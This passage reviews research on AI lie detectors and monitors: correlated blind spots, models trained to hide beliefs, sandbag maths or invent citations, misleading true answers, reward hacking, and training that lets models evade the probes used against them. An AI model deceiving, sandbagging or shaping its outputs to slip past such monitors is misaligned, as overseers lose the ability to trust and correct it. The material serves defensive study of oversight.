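Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, and showed that this can make simultaneous failures less likely. For two detection methods with miss probabilities *t*_A and *t*_B, the joint miss rate is

E[*t*_A] × E[*t*_B] + Cov(*t*_A, *t*_B).

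The covariance is positive if lies that are hard for one method to detect tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A misses lies in one half of the set 10% of the time and lies in the other half 70% of the time, while method B misses them 70% and 10% of the time, respectively. Each method misses 40% of the lies overall, but only 7% are missed by both, compared with 25% for two detectors built by method A.

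In the earlier example, both detectors missed concealed-goal lies more often than instructed lies, so the covariance was positive. Its value of 0.08 accounts for all 80 of the extra joint misses in 1,000 lies.

Judges and probes may sometimes have opposite weaknesses. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on prompted lies told by a range of open-weight models. The judge scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, close to guessing, and 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, while the instruction-pair probe scored 0.84 on both. The judge also did badly on three older Gemma models, scoring 0.52 to 0.60. Llama 3.3 and these Gemma models don't write out their reasoning before answering, so the judge had much less to read. But these are differences between models, and they don't show whether the covariance is negative for lies told by a single model. To find that out, a developer would have to compare the two detectors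 lie by lie.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

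Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 130 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The programs had 45 faults, about half of which were shared by two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up the same habits from the same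 teachers.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common misconceptions. The second possibility is a particular concern for detectors, because tuning every generation on the same benchmark of known lies may improve each one while making the remaining misses more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off for programs, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

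The experiment used small programs, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that the result would hold for other problems. But Littlewood and colleagues report that later experiments also found evidence against independence. They add that using several programs still helped on average in every controlled experiment they knew of. The majority answer from three of the 27 programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program's answer, though some trios did worse than some single programs.

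### Lies that models learn in training

The best evidence of a shared weakness in deception detectors comes from Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. On prompted lies, all four of their detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The team then tested the detectors on 13 models it had trained to hide something. Some assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others invented citations when answering questions about AI safety, or deliberately did badly on mathematics problems posed in English.

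To make each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 synthetic questions under that prompt. They had GPT-5.5 make small corrections and discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Then they removed the system prompt and trained the model on the remaining responses. To test each model, they asked about its hidden behaviour and about similar behaviours it didn't have. For example, they also asked a model that hid its belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age.

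| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The figures are medians, except for the judge's range on prompted lies, which gives the judge's scores on the two Qwen models from which the researchers made all 13.

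If the first three detectors had the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, their scores on trained lies would imply recalls of about 5%, 31% and 1%. All three would then miss between 63% and 69% of the lies, depending on how far their catches overlapped. These figures are rough, because they combine medians from different models and the actual false-alarm rates may have been different. But when detectors are this weak, most of their joint misses come from low recall, and overlap makes little difference.

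Better thresholds probably wouldn't help much. The two probes each had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, and the follow-up questions had a median of 0.62. If scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 9% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The judge had an advantage because of how the researchers chose their training examples. To be sure that the models were lying, they trained them on reasoning that stated the hidden belief. In one example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. The judge could read this reasoning, which was the same kind of evidence the researchers had used to establish that the model was lying. Cooney and colleagues say that this partly explains the judge's score. A model that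 kept its beliefs out of its reasoning would be harder for the judge to catch. The customer-support model described earlier did this, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of its false denials.

In the earlier test, the model was only prompted to hide the user's gender, not trained to. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on that model but the instruction-pair probe did not, so training seems to explain only the decline of the "did you lie?" probe. The unrelated follow-up questions also failed on the prompted model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51. The researchers had refitted every detector except the judge to each trained model, so outdated detectors do not explain the failures on those models.

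It isn't clear how far the result extends. All 13 models came from two closely related Qwen models. Their training data came from prompted responses, so they may still resemble prompted models. Lies that emerge in some other way during training could be easier or harder to detect.

### How to show that a model believes otherwise

A detector hasn't missed a lie if the model believes what it says. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight models that other researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. In several cases, the original researchers had checked only the models' behaviour. One team wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

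Many of these models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. The ordinary version claimed to have a hidden objective that nobody had given it. It also gave false answers to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions by claiming behaviours such as inventing citations, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model can't report on its own behaviour, a false answer about that behaviour may be a mistake rather than a lie, and several detectors may all be right not to flag it.

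Written reasoning is better evidence of a belief, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can learn to produce the right sort of reasoning out of habit. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested whether the hidden beliefs affected other tasks, such as translating first-person sentences into French, where the form of some words depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on their belief about the user's gender 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B did so 78% of the time. The models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions. An earlier model from another team, which was supposed to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

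All such checks are circular in a way that Smith and colleagues had already described. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a kind of lie detection. So a test set can only include lies that some method can expose in some setting, and any other lie is either left out or labelled as honest.

This can make detectors look better than they are. In the earlier example, detectors miss the easy half of the lies 10% of the time and the hard half 70% of the time. If the researchers' method of confirming lies has the same weaknesses, it confirms 90% of the easy lies and 30% of the hard ones, so easy lies make up three quarters of the test set. A new detector then appears to miss 25% of lies instead of 40%, and five detectors appear to jointly miss 4.2% instead of 8.4%.

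The bias is smaller if the researchers confirm beliefs with a method that works very differently from the detectors. But Cooney and colleagues note that nobody knows how far making a belief visible to one method also makes it visible to others. Training a model to state its secret in its reasoning may also make it represent the secret more clearly in its activations.

Wrong labels have the opposite effect. An honest statement mislabelled as a lie looks like a perfect blind spot, because the better the detectors are, the more reliably they all fail to flag it. In the set of Llama lies described earlier, an automated reviewer rejected 34% of the labels. If the reviewer is right, five otherwise perfect detectors with 1% false-alarm rates would still appear to jointly miss at least 32% of the lies. Some of the labelling errors may come from the questions, which were taken from WMDP, a multiple-choice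 test of hazardous knowledge. A separate automated check marked 20% of its questions as having a wrong official answer, and another 10% as having several correct answers, an ambiguous answer or no correct answer. It therefore makes sense for developers to recheck the labels on joint misses before calling them a shared blind spot.

Some uses of a detector don't require proof of what the model believes. A developer who only wants to find models that pursue a harmful goal may only need to show that a model pursues it and that the detector helps to reveal this. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors could plausibly help in this way, as one auditing tool among several. A high-confidence claim that a model does not believe it has some goal does depend on beliefs, and they consider such a claim out of reach.

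### Deception that nobody asked for

Putting the facts in the prompt partly avoids the problem of proving what the model believes, since the model has at least been given the truth. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios like this. In one, an assistant knows that hackers have stolen a hotel's guest data, and the manager asks for a security report.

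For each scenario, the researchers collected one truthful and one deceptive reply from the same Llama model. They got most of the deceptive replies by adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." In the test set, 271 of the 2,979 deceptive replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 122 of the 2,928 from Llama 3.3 70B came without such an instruction.

On the full set, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger one. But it flagged only about 24 of the smaller model's spontaneous deceptive replies (9%) and two or three of the larger model's (2%). These replies were too rare to lower the overall AUROC much. On the larger model, they made up 4% of the deceptive replies, so a probe that ranked them no better than chance could still reach 0.98 if it ranked all the others perfectly.

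The spontaneous replies may have come from harder scenarios. To check, Hollinsworth and colleagues paired each deceptive reply with the truthful reply to the same scenario and measured how often each of two probes scored the deceptive one higher. One probe was trained on the model's own replies and the other on replies written by people or other models.

| Probe's training examples | Spontaneous deception, Llama 3.1 8B | Spontaneous deception, Llama 3.3 70B |
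|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Replies from people or other models | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Guessing would give 0.5, and the figures on instructed deception were between 0.90 and 1.00. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that two detectors built from different examples share a blind spot, though it doesn't show whether they missed the same replies.

The probes may have learned to recognise blatant lying. Some of the instructed replies are almost theatrical. In one, the assistant gives a "nervous smile" and lowers its voice before praising a failing advertising campaign. The spontaneous replies mostly mislead by leaving things out, using euphemisms or stressing flattering details, so a probe that relied on obvious signs of deceit would miss them.

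However, many of these replies may not be deceptive, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system whether donation shipments are safe, after an audit found that explosives got through. The "deceptive" reply discloses this in nearly the same words as the truthful one. The probe gave both replies about the same low score, which seems reasonable.

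The researchers' sampling method could have produced many such errors. They sampled replies repeatedly until a judge, GPT-4o mini, had labelled one as truthful and one as deceptive. Suppose that a model without instructions deceives in 2% of its replies, and that the judge wrongly labels 2% of honest replies as deceptive. About half of the replies labelled deceptive would then be honest. If an instruction made the model deceive in 90% of its replies, only about 0.2% of the replies that the same judge labelled deceptive would be honest. Labels for spontaneous deception are therefore likely to be much less accurate than labels for instructed deception.

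Wrong labels are unlikely to explain everything. If the probe always ranked real deception correctly and ranked mislabelled replies at random, 94% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce a figure of 0.53, and 56% to produce 0.72. The definition of deception probably matters too, because the judge's instructions counted "omitting important details" as deception, and a reply that leaves something out may contain no lie. There are fewer than 400 spontaneous replies, so people could sort them by hand into false statements, misleading omissions and honest replies. A low detection rate on the false statements would be much better evidence of a blind spot for lies.

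### Misleading statements that are true

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tests whether truth probes can detect deception by statements that are true but misleading. It introduces the test with the example of Samuel Bronston, a witness in an American bankruptcy case who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but wrongly suggested that he had never had one himself.

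Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and a misleading one that wasn't false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the honest answer is that they are herbivores, the lie is that they are carnivores, and the misleading answer describes what most African predators hunt. When told to mislead without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times, and Mistral 7B chose it 22 times, fewer than guessing would produce.

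The questions were based on statements from an existing collection of true and false sentences. Berger trained probes on about 3,700 other statements from the same collection, then ran all three answers to each question through the models. Berger trained and tested one version of each probe on single statements, and the other on statements that each followed a question, as in a conversation.

| Model | Format | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
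|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversation | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Conversation | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conversation | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The single-statement probes flagged far fewer misleading answers than lies. This was correct for lie detectors, because the misleading statements weren't false. The gap comes from the definition of lying, so any generation of truth probe will have it if it works as intended. A developer who wants to catch misleading truths needs a detector with a different target, and collecting more true and false statements won't help.

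The conversational probes flagged many more of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. Berger suggests that they may have detected deceptiveness as well as truth. They may also have responded to the fact that the misleading answers don't quite answer the question. Mistral's results fit this second explanation. Its conversational probe flagged more misleading answers than lies, but could tell true statements from false ones only 61% of the time on the original data. The test included no honest but off-topic answers, and adding some would help distinguish the two explanations.

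The models in the probe test also hadn't chosen to mislead anyone, since Berger supplied all the answers. A better detector might compare the model's representation of what is true with its representation of what the listener will believe after the reply. Berger proposes training probes on such representations of other people's beliefs. Such a probe could in principle catch Bronston's answer as well as an outright lie, but only if the model represents its listener's beliefs and uses that representation when it deceives. It remains uncertain whether models do this.

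## What changes when a detector is used to train the model

Developers can use a deception detector to train a model as well as to monitor it, for example by penalising replies that the detector flags. This changes which lies the model tells, and therefore how well every detector seems to work afterwards. Training tends to remove the lies that the detector flags, but those it misses may remain or even become more common. A new detector built from the flagged examples can also miss the same lies as the old one.

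### Selection by an earlier detector

In the example of 1,000 lies, the old detector catches 600 and the new one catches 700, including 500 that both catch. If the developer trains the model using the old detector, and this removes exactly the 600 lies it catches, 400 lies remain. The new detector catches 200 of these, so its recall falls from 70% to 50%, although the detector itself has not changed.

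The fall comes from the overlap between the two detectors' misses. If they were independent, the new detector would catch 280 of the 400 lies that the old one misses, and its recall would still be 70%. Training that removes only some of the flagged lies has a smaller effect:

| Share of flagged lies removed | Lies left | Old detector's recall | New detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60% | 70% |
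| Half | 700 | 43% | 64% |
| 90% | 460 | 13% | 54% |
| All | 400 | 0% | 50% |

The old detector catches nothing in the last row because training has already removed every lie it could catch. If a later round of training brought the same lies back, the old detector could catch 600 of them again, including 100 that the new detector misses. The developer can check this by running the old detector on stored copies of the original lies. Whether to keep it also depends on how likely the lies are to return, which this test doesn't measure.

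A detector with zero recall at its original threshold may still have informative scores. The idealised probe from earlier catches 75% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. If training removes those lies, the probe's AUROC on the remaining quarter is still about 0.94, and lowering the threshold to a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 65% of them.

### What happens to the lies that a detector misses

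Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training a model with a lie detector can greatly increase the number of unflagged lies. They used about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful reply with one that contradicted facts in the prompt. A linear probe decided which replies went to a careful reviewer, and a cheaper reviewer who tended to prefer undetected lies judged the rest. Both reviewers were simulated. With the rewards they chose, an unflagged lie beat the truth 73% of the time, while a flagged lie did so 12% of the time.

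They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these preferences in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and a second model, trained on the preferences, scores them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs without generating new replies. Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its replies.

| Training method | Probe's recall when labelling | Replies that were lies after training |
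|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With the weaker probe, reinforcement learning made lying about four times as common. Nearly all the replies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above typical honest replies. Cundy and Gleave point out that a lower threshold could still catch those, though it would also cause more false alarms.

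Training can also reduce behaviour that the detector misses. The evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a method called GRAFT in six environments, using detectors that catch 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks they could in principle detect. GRAFT often cut hacking significantly even at 10%. At every detection rate, it left less hacking than a simple penalty, although the model often did worse on the intended task.

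The pattern of a detector's misses may matter more than their number. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the small model Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a loophole in the scoring. They compared a real probe and judge with simulated monitors that made random errors. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Monitors that make random errors still penalise every kind of hack some of the time, whereas monitors with a shared blind spot almost never penalise one kind.

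### Fewer lies or fewer detected lies

After training with a detector, its count of flagged lies can't show how many lies are left. Suppose the old detector flagged 600 of the model's 1,000 lies before training and flags none on the same number of prompts afterwards. At least three outcomes fit this result, and the new detector can help distinguish them if the developer has kept it out of training:

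| Outcome of training | Lies left | Old detector flags | New detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops lying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the flagged lies disappear | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Lies like the old detector's misses replace the flagged ones | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

The table leaves out false alarms and assumes that the new detector catches half of the lies that the old one misses. The new detector starts at 700 flags. A fall to 200 flags would mean that 400 lies remain, while a fall to 500 would mean that all 1,000 remain. A developer who assumed that the new detector's recall was still 70% would estimate about 286 lies from 200 flags, instead of the actual 400. A held-out detector that missed every lie the old one missed would not help, because it would flag nothing in all three cases.

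Hollinsworth and colleagues faced this problem when they extended Cundy and Gleave's method to larger models, in the same study that tested spontaneous deception. Their main measure was the share of all replies that were deceptive but unflagged. When the probe used for labelling had 99% recall, this share fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. They note that a lower share can mean either that a model is more honest or that more of its lies are detectable. For example, in 1,000 replies, the share would be 14% both for a model that told 150 lies, of which the probe caught 10, and for a model that told 700 lies, of which the probe caught 560.

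Greater honesty seems to be the main explanation in this case. GPT-4o labelled which of the trained models' replies were deceptive, and its labels were not used as a reward in training. At a recall of 90% or more, detected deception was low too, so total deception had fallen. The exact figures are less certain, because GPT-4o consistently found more deception when given revised instructions, though the trend was the same, and because the 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single training run.

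The 99% also applies only to the threshold used during labelling. The researchers measured undetected deception by applying a cutoff of 0.999 to the probe's scores in every experiment. This made the models comparable, but a developer using a different cutoff would get different rates from the same replies.

### Probes updated during training

A developer can refit a probe as the model changes or use the same one throughout. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with two kinds that are refitted after every change to the model. A continuously updated probe starts each refit from its current weights, and a retrained probe starts from scratch.

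The honesty experiment used Qwen3 14B and probes fitted to instructed lies from Liars' Bench. The researchers measured honesty on 100 questions from MASK by checking whether the model's answer under pressure contradicted its stated belief. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after training with a continuously updated linear probe. With several probes at each layer, it reached 0.70 for non-linear probes and 0.75 for linear ones. General ability stayed about the same.

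These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest MASK honesty among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so choosing the highest of many scores favours checkpoints that did well by chance. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new MASK questions would give a fairer estimate.

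The main comparison of the three kinds of probe comes from a parallel experiment on harmful requests. With frozen probes, the training penalty fell to zero but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuously updated probes reduced harmfulness much further, and retrained probes gave similar results. Over the whole of training, the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction. The rotation of these harmfulness probes doesn't show how far an honesty probe would turn.

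Probes fitted anew to the models trained for honesty could still separate honest from dishonest replies. On held-out examples of instructed lies, their AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. On MASK, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 to 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 it scored before training. The instructed lies came from a stored collection, so a high AUROC on them doesn't show that the probe would catch the lies that the trained model still tells.

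Wong and colleagues found that one probe did get worse. They built it from examples of deception and related behaviour and used it to penalise reward hacking, at a threshold that produced many false alarms. In one training run, the model showed no reward hacking. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of its replies at the start and almost none by the end.

Although the model wasn't hacking, the probe's recall on a fixed set of hacks from other models fell from 89% before the run to 48% after it. Selection can't explain the fall, because the hacks were the same both times. The training had changed the model's activations in a way that made hacks harder for the probe to detect. This was only one run, but it shows why a developer should test the old detector on stored cases even when the model's behaviour looks fine.

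### Labels inherited from an earlier detector

A detector can also pass its blind spots to the next detector through the training data. Suppose the old detector scans 10,000 statements, of which 1,000 are lies. It flags 600 of the lies and 90 honest statements. Reviewers check these 690 and label them correctly, but the developer labels everything else honest, including the 400 missed lies. A detector trained on these labels learns to give low scores to lies like those 400.

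If the developer uses the same labels for testing, the results can also favour the wrong detector. Here the new detector flags 700 lies as before, along with 90 honest statements:

| Detector | True recall | Apparent recall | True false-alarm rate | Apparent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| New | 70% | 83% | 1% | 3.1% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.3% |

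The old detector appears to beat both the new detector and a perfect one. The 200 lies that only the new detector catches are counted as its false alarms.

Leaving out the unflagged statements avoids the wrong labels but still skews the sample. In the earlier breakdown, half of the 1,000 lies conceal a goal, but the old detector catches only 140 of those and 460 of the instructed lies. As a result, only 23% of the lies available to train its successor conceal a goal. To fix this, the developer needs to find examples another way, such as by reviewing a random sample of unflagged statements.

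Hollinsworth and colleagues saw a related effect in the reward model, a second model that scores replies during reinforcement learning. They trained it on labels that depended on the probe's flags, then measured how often it scored an unflagged lie above an honest reply. The stronger this preference, the more undetected deception the final model tended to produce, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.94 depending on the model. The preference weakened as the probe's recall rose. The effect was built into the experiment because the simulated reviewers preferred undetected lies. The result therefore shows how a second model can inherit a detector's blind spots, but not how often this happens in practice.

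False alarms can also end up in the labels. In one version of the method, the developer rejects every flagged reply without reviewing it, which penalises honest replies that the probe flags by mistake. In the later study, this worked about as well as the full version, even with many false alarms. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary results, however, there was more deception when recall was between 90% and 100% and false alarms became common. False alarms are especially likely when the probe is trained on data other than the fine-tuning conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at 90% recall, a probe trained on those conversations flagged 0.3% of honest Llama replies, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%.

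Even perfect labels can leave out behaviour that matters. Wong and colleagues used correct labels to drop every reward hack from training, yet hacking still took over in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack excluded failed attempts and replies that used the loophole but also solved the problem, so training could still reinforce both.

### Keeping a detector out of training

A detector is fully held out only if it doesn't affect the rewards, the training labels or the choice of checkpoint. It also shouldn't learn from labels that came from the detector used in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of separate monitoring to check whether the model has adapted to the training detector.

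A detector used only to reject finished models gives better evidence about a model than one the model was trained against. Matt MacDermott illustrates this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) with a search for a French speaker. If someone asks passers-by to translate an unfamiliar phrase into French, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if a poster announces the phrase and offers a large prize, people who don't speak French can look up the translation, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that someone speaks it.

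Such a check can still be weak. In MacDermott's example, only 1% of models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. If the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, the check also selects for problems that the detector misses. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott's essay, argues that it is better to keep some measures out of training, because what developers leave out determines how well they can measure alignment.

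If a held-out detector's recall changes after training, the developer needs to know whether a change in the mix of cases caused it. Anwar and colleagues checked this when their monitor's recall on cheating in programming tasks rose. They recalculated recall on tasks where the earlier model had also cheated, and separately on the most common kind of cheating. On both subsets, recall was at least as high as on all the cheating, whereas for the earlier model it had been below 2%. A different mix of tasks or cheating methods therefore couldn't explain the rise. A developer could use the same check when a lie detector's recall falls.

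A detector can become less accurate even when it is held out of training. When Wong and colleagues trained models using one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, tested on the same runs, fell by 30% to 34%, with confidence intervals spanning 12% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the judges or their prompts may have been too weak. Another possible explanation is that the judges already had similar blind spots, so training that favored lies the first judge missed also favored lies the others missed.

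A held-out detector is therefore likely to be more useful if its method and training examples differ from those of the detector used to train the model. An old detector could work, as long as it wasn't used in any earlier round of training and still works on the new checkpoint. The developer has to reserve it before training starts, because removing it later doesn't undo its effect on the model.

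## Estimating how many lies no detector caught

After deploying a model, a developer can have people check the statements that two detectors flag, then count the lies that both detectors caught and those that each caught alone. The number that both missed is still unknown, because those lies are among the unflagged statements. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count wild animals, can estimate this number from the overlap between what the two detectors caught. The estimate will usually be too low, because detectors tend to miss the same lies. The developer can also plant known lies or review a random sample of unflagged statements, though either method can miss important kinds of lie.

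### The two-list estimate

An ecologist catches *n*₁ animals, marks them and lets them go, then later catches *n*₂ animals and finds that *m* of them have marks. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population of *N* animals, then *m*/*n*₂ = *n*₁/*N*, so

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

For detectors, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of lies that each one catches, and *m* is the number that both catch. In the main example, the old detector catches 600 lies and the new one 700, including 500 that both catch. The formula estimates a total of 600 × 700 / 500 = 840 lies. Together the detectors catch 800, so the developer would conclude that both miss 40, when they actually both miss 200.

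The formula assumes that the old detector has the same recall on all lies as on the lies that the new one catches. The old detector catches 500 of the 700 lies that the new one catches, or 71%, but only 100 of the 300 that the new one misses, so its real recall is 60%. The lies that the new detector catches are easier than average, so the old detector's recall is higher on them than on all lies.

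El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula from the odds ratio, *ad*/*bc* in the earlier notation, which equals 1 when the detectors are independent. Setting it to 1 gives *d* = *bc*/*a* = 100 × 200 / 500 = 40. The true odds ratio here is 5, so the true number of joint misses is 5 × 40 = 200. But the developer can't calculate the odds ratio from *a*, *b* and *c*, because any number of joint misses fits those three counts.

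Estimating each kind of lie separately can help. In the main example, the formula gives 460 × 475 / 437 = 500 for the instructed lies and 140 × 225 / 63 = 500 for those that conceal a goal. These add up to exactly 1,000 because the detectors are independent within each kind. Some real lies of each kind will still be harder to detect than others, so separate estimates will probably reduce the error without removing it.

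If the detectors have opposite weaknesses, the estimate is too high. In the earlier example, each detector missed 40% of lies, but only 7% escaped both. Out of 1,000 lies, each would catch 600 and both would catch 270. The formula would then estimate a total of 1,333 lies, with 403 missed by both detectors instead of the actual 70.

### What has to be true for the estimate to work

The two-list formula depends on five assumptions:

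1. Both detectors score the same fixed set of statements. If the old detector ran in spring and the new one in autumn, they had different lies to find.
2. The developer correctly matches the lies that both detectors flag.
3. Every flag that the developer counts is a real lie.
4. Whether one detector catches a lie has no bearing on whether the other does.
5. Every lie has some chance of detection.

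Matching the two detectors' catches is easy if both score numbered statements, but harder if one flags a sentence and the other a whole conversation. If the developer overlooks 50 of the 500 shared catches, the estimated total rises from 840 lies to 933. If the developer instead adds 50 false matches, it falls to 764.

False alarms usually inflate the estimate, because each detector raises many that the other doesn't. Suppose the 1,000 lies are mixed with 9,000 honest statements, and each detector wrongly flags 90 of those, including ten that both flag. If the developer didn't check any flags, they would calculate 690 × 790 / 510 = 1,069 lies. This is closer to the truth than 840, but only because the false alarms happen to offset the shared misses. With 99,000 honest statements and the same rates, the estimate would be 4,405.

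Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in a very large computer-checked mathematical proof. They searched the proof's source text for places where one file used a result from another, and compared the matches with a list from the compiled files, which they took as complete. About 18% of the matches were false, and the two-list estimate was 1.22 times the true number. They point out that this follows from arithmetic, because when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the share of the other list's entries that are real (its precision).

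So people have to check the flags first. If there are too many to check, the developer can check a random sample from each of three groups (flagged by both detectors, only the old one, or only the new one) and scale each result up to its whole group.

### Three or more detectors

With three detectors, the developer can count seven groups of lies, from those that only one detector caught to those that all three caught. This is enough to allow for some dependence between each pair, using what statisticians call a log-linear model. The developer still has to assume that there is no three-way interaction, which means that the odds ratio between two detectors is the same for lies that the third catches as for lies that it misses. Writing *n* with a 1 for each detector that caught the lie and a 0 for each that missed it, the estimate of the joint misses is then

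*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁).

To see how well this works, take three detectors from the same recipe, each missing 10% of the easy half of 1,000 lies and 70% of the hard half. On average, all three catch 378 lies, each pair alone catches 72, each detector alone catches 78, and 172 escape. The developer sees 828 lies and could estimate the total in several ways:

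| Method | Estimated lies |
|---|---|
| Two-list formula, using any pair | 800 |
| Jackknife | 984 |
| Log-linear model with pairwise dependence | 1,309 |
| True number | 1,000 |

The two-list formula estimates fewer lies than the detectors have already caught. The log-linear model estimates too many, because variation in how hard lies are to catch also creates a three-way interaction. The jackknife is designed for animals or defects that vary in how easy they are to catch. Its simplest version for three detectors adds two thirds of the lies that exactly one detector caught, here 156. It does well in this example but might not with other mixtures of easy and hard lies.

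The developer can't choose between these answers by checking which statistical model fits best. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield show that no observed counts can contradict the assumption of no highest-order interaction. If the model also told 200 lies that none of the detectors could ever flag, all seven counts and every estimate in the table would be the same.

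### A test on missing agent actions

Capture-recapture can work well when the lists miss things for unrelated reasons. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while two logs tracked the actions, then shut down the relays that carried both logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so both lost records. A third record captured only the final state of the environment, so it missed actions that later ones had undone or overwritten. A separate ledger held the true count.

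A run had about 330 actions, and on average 7% of them appeared in no record. Theodoro combined the two logs into one list, used the end state as the other, and widened the confidence interval to allow for differences between sessions. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the median error was about four actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly because the laptop running the experiment slept or ran low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too few to show that coverage reached the 90% target set in advance.

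Without the end-state record, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The two logs had lost records in the same outage, so comparing them gave little information about what both had missed. Two probes built from similar examples could likewise miss the same lies.

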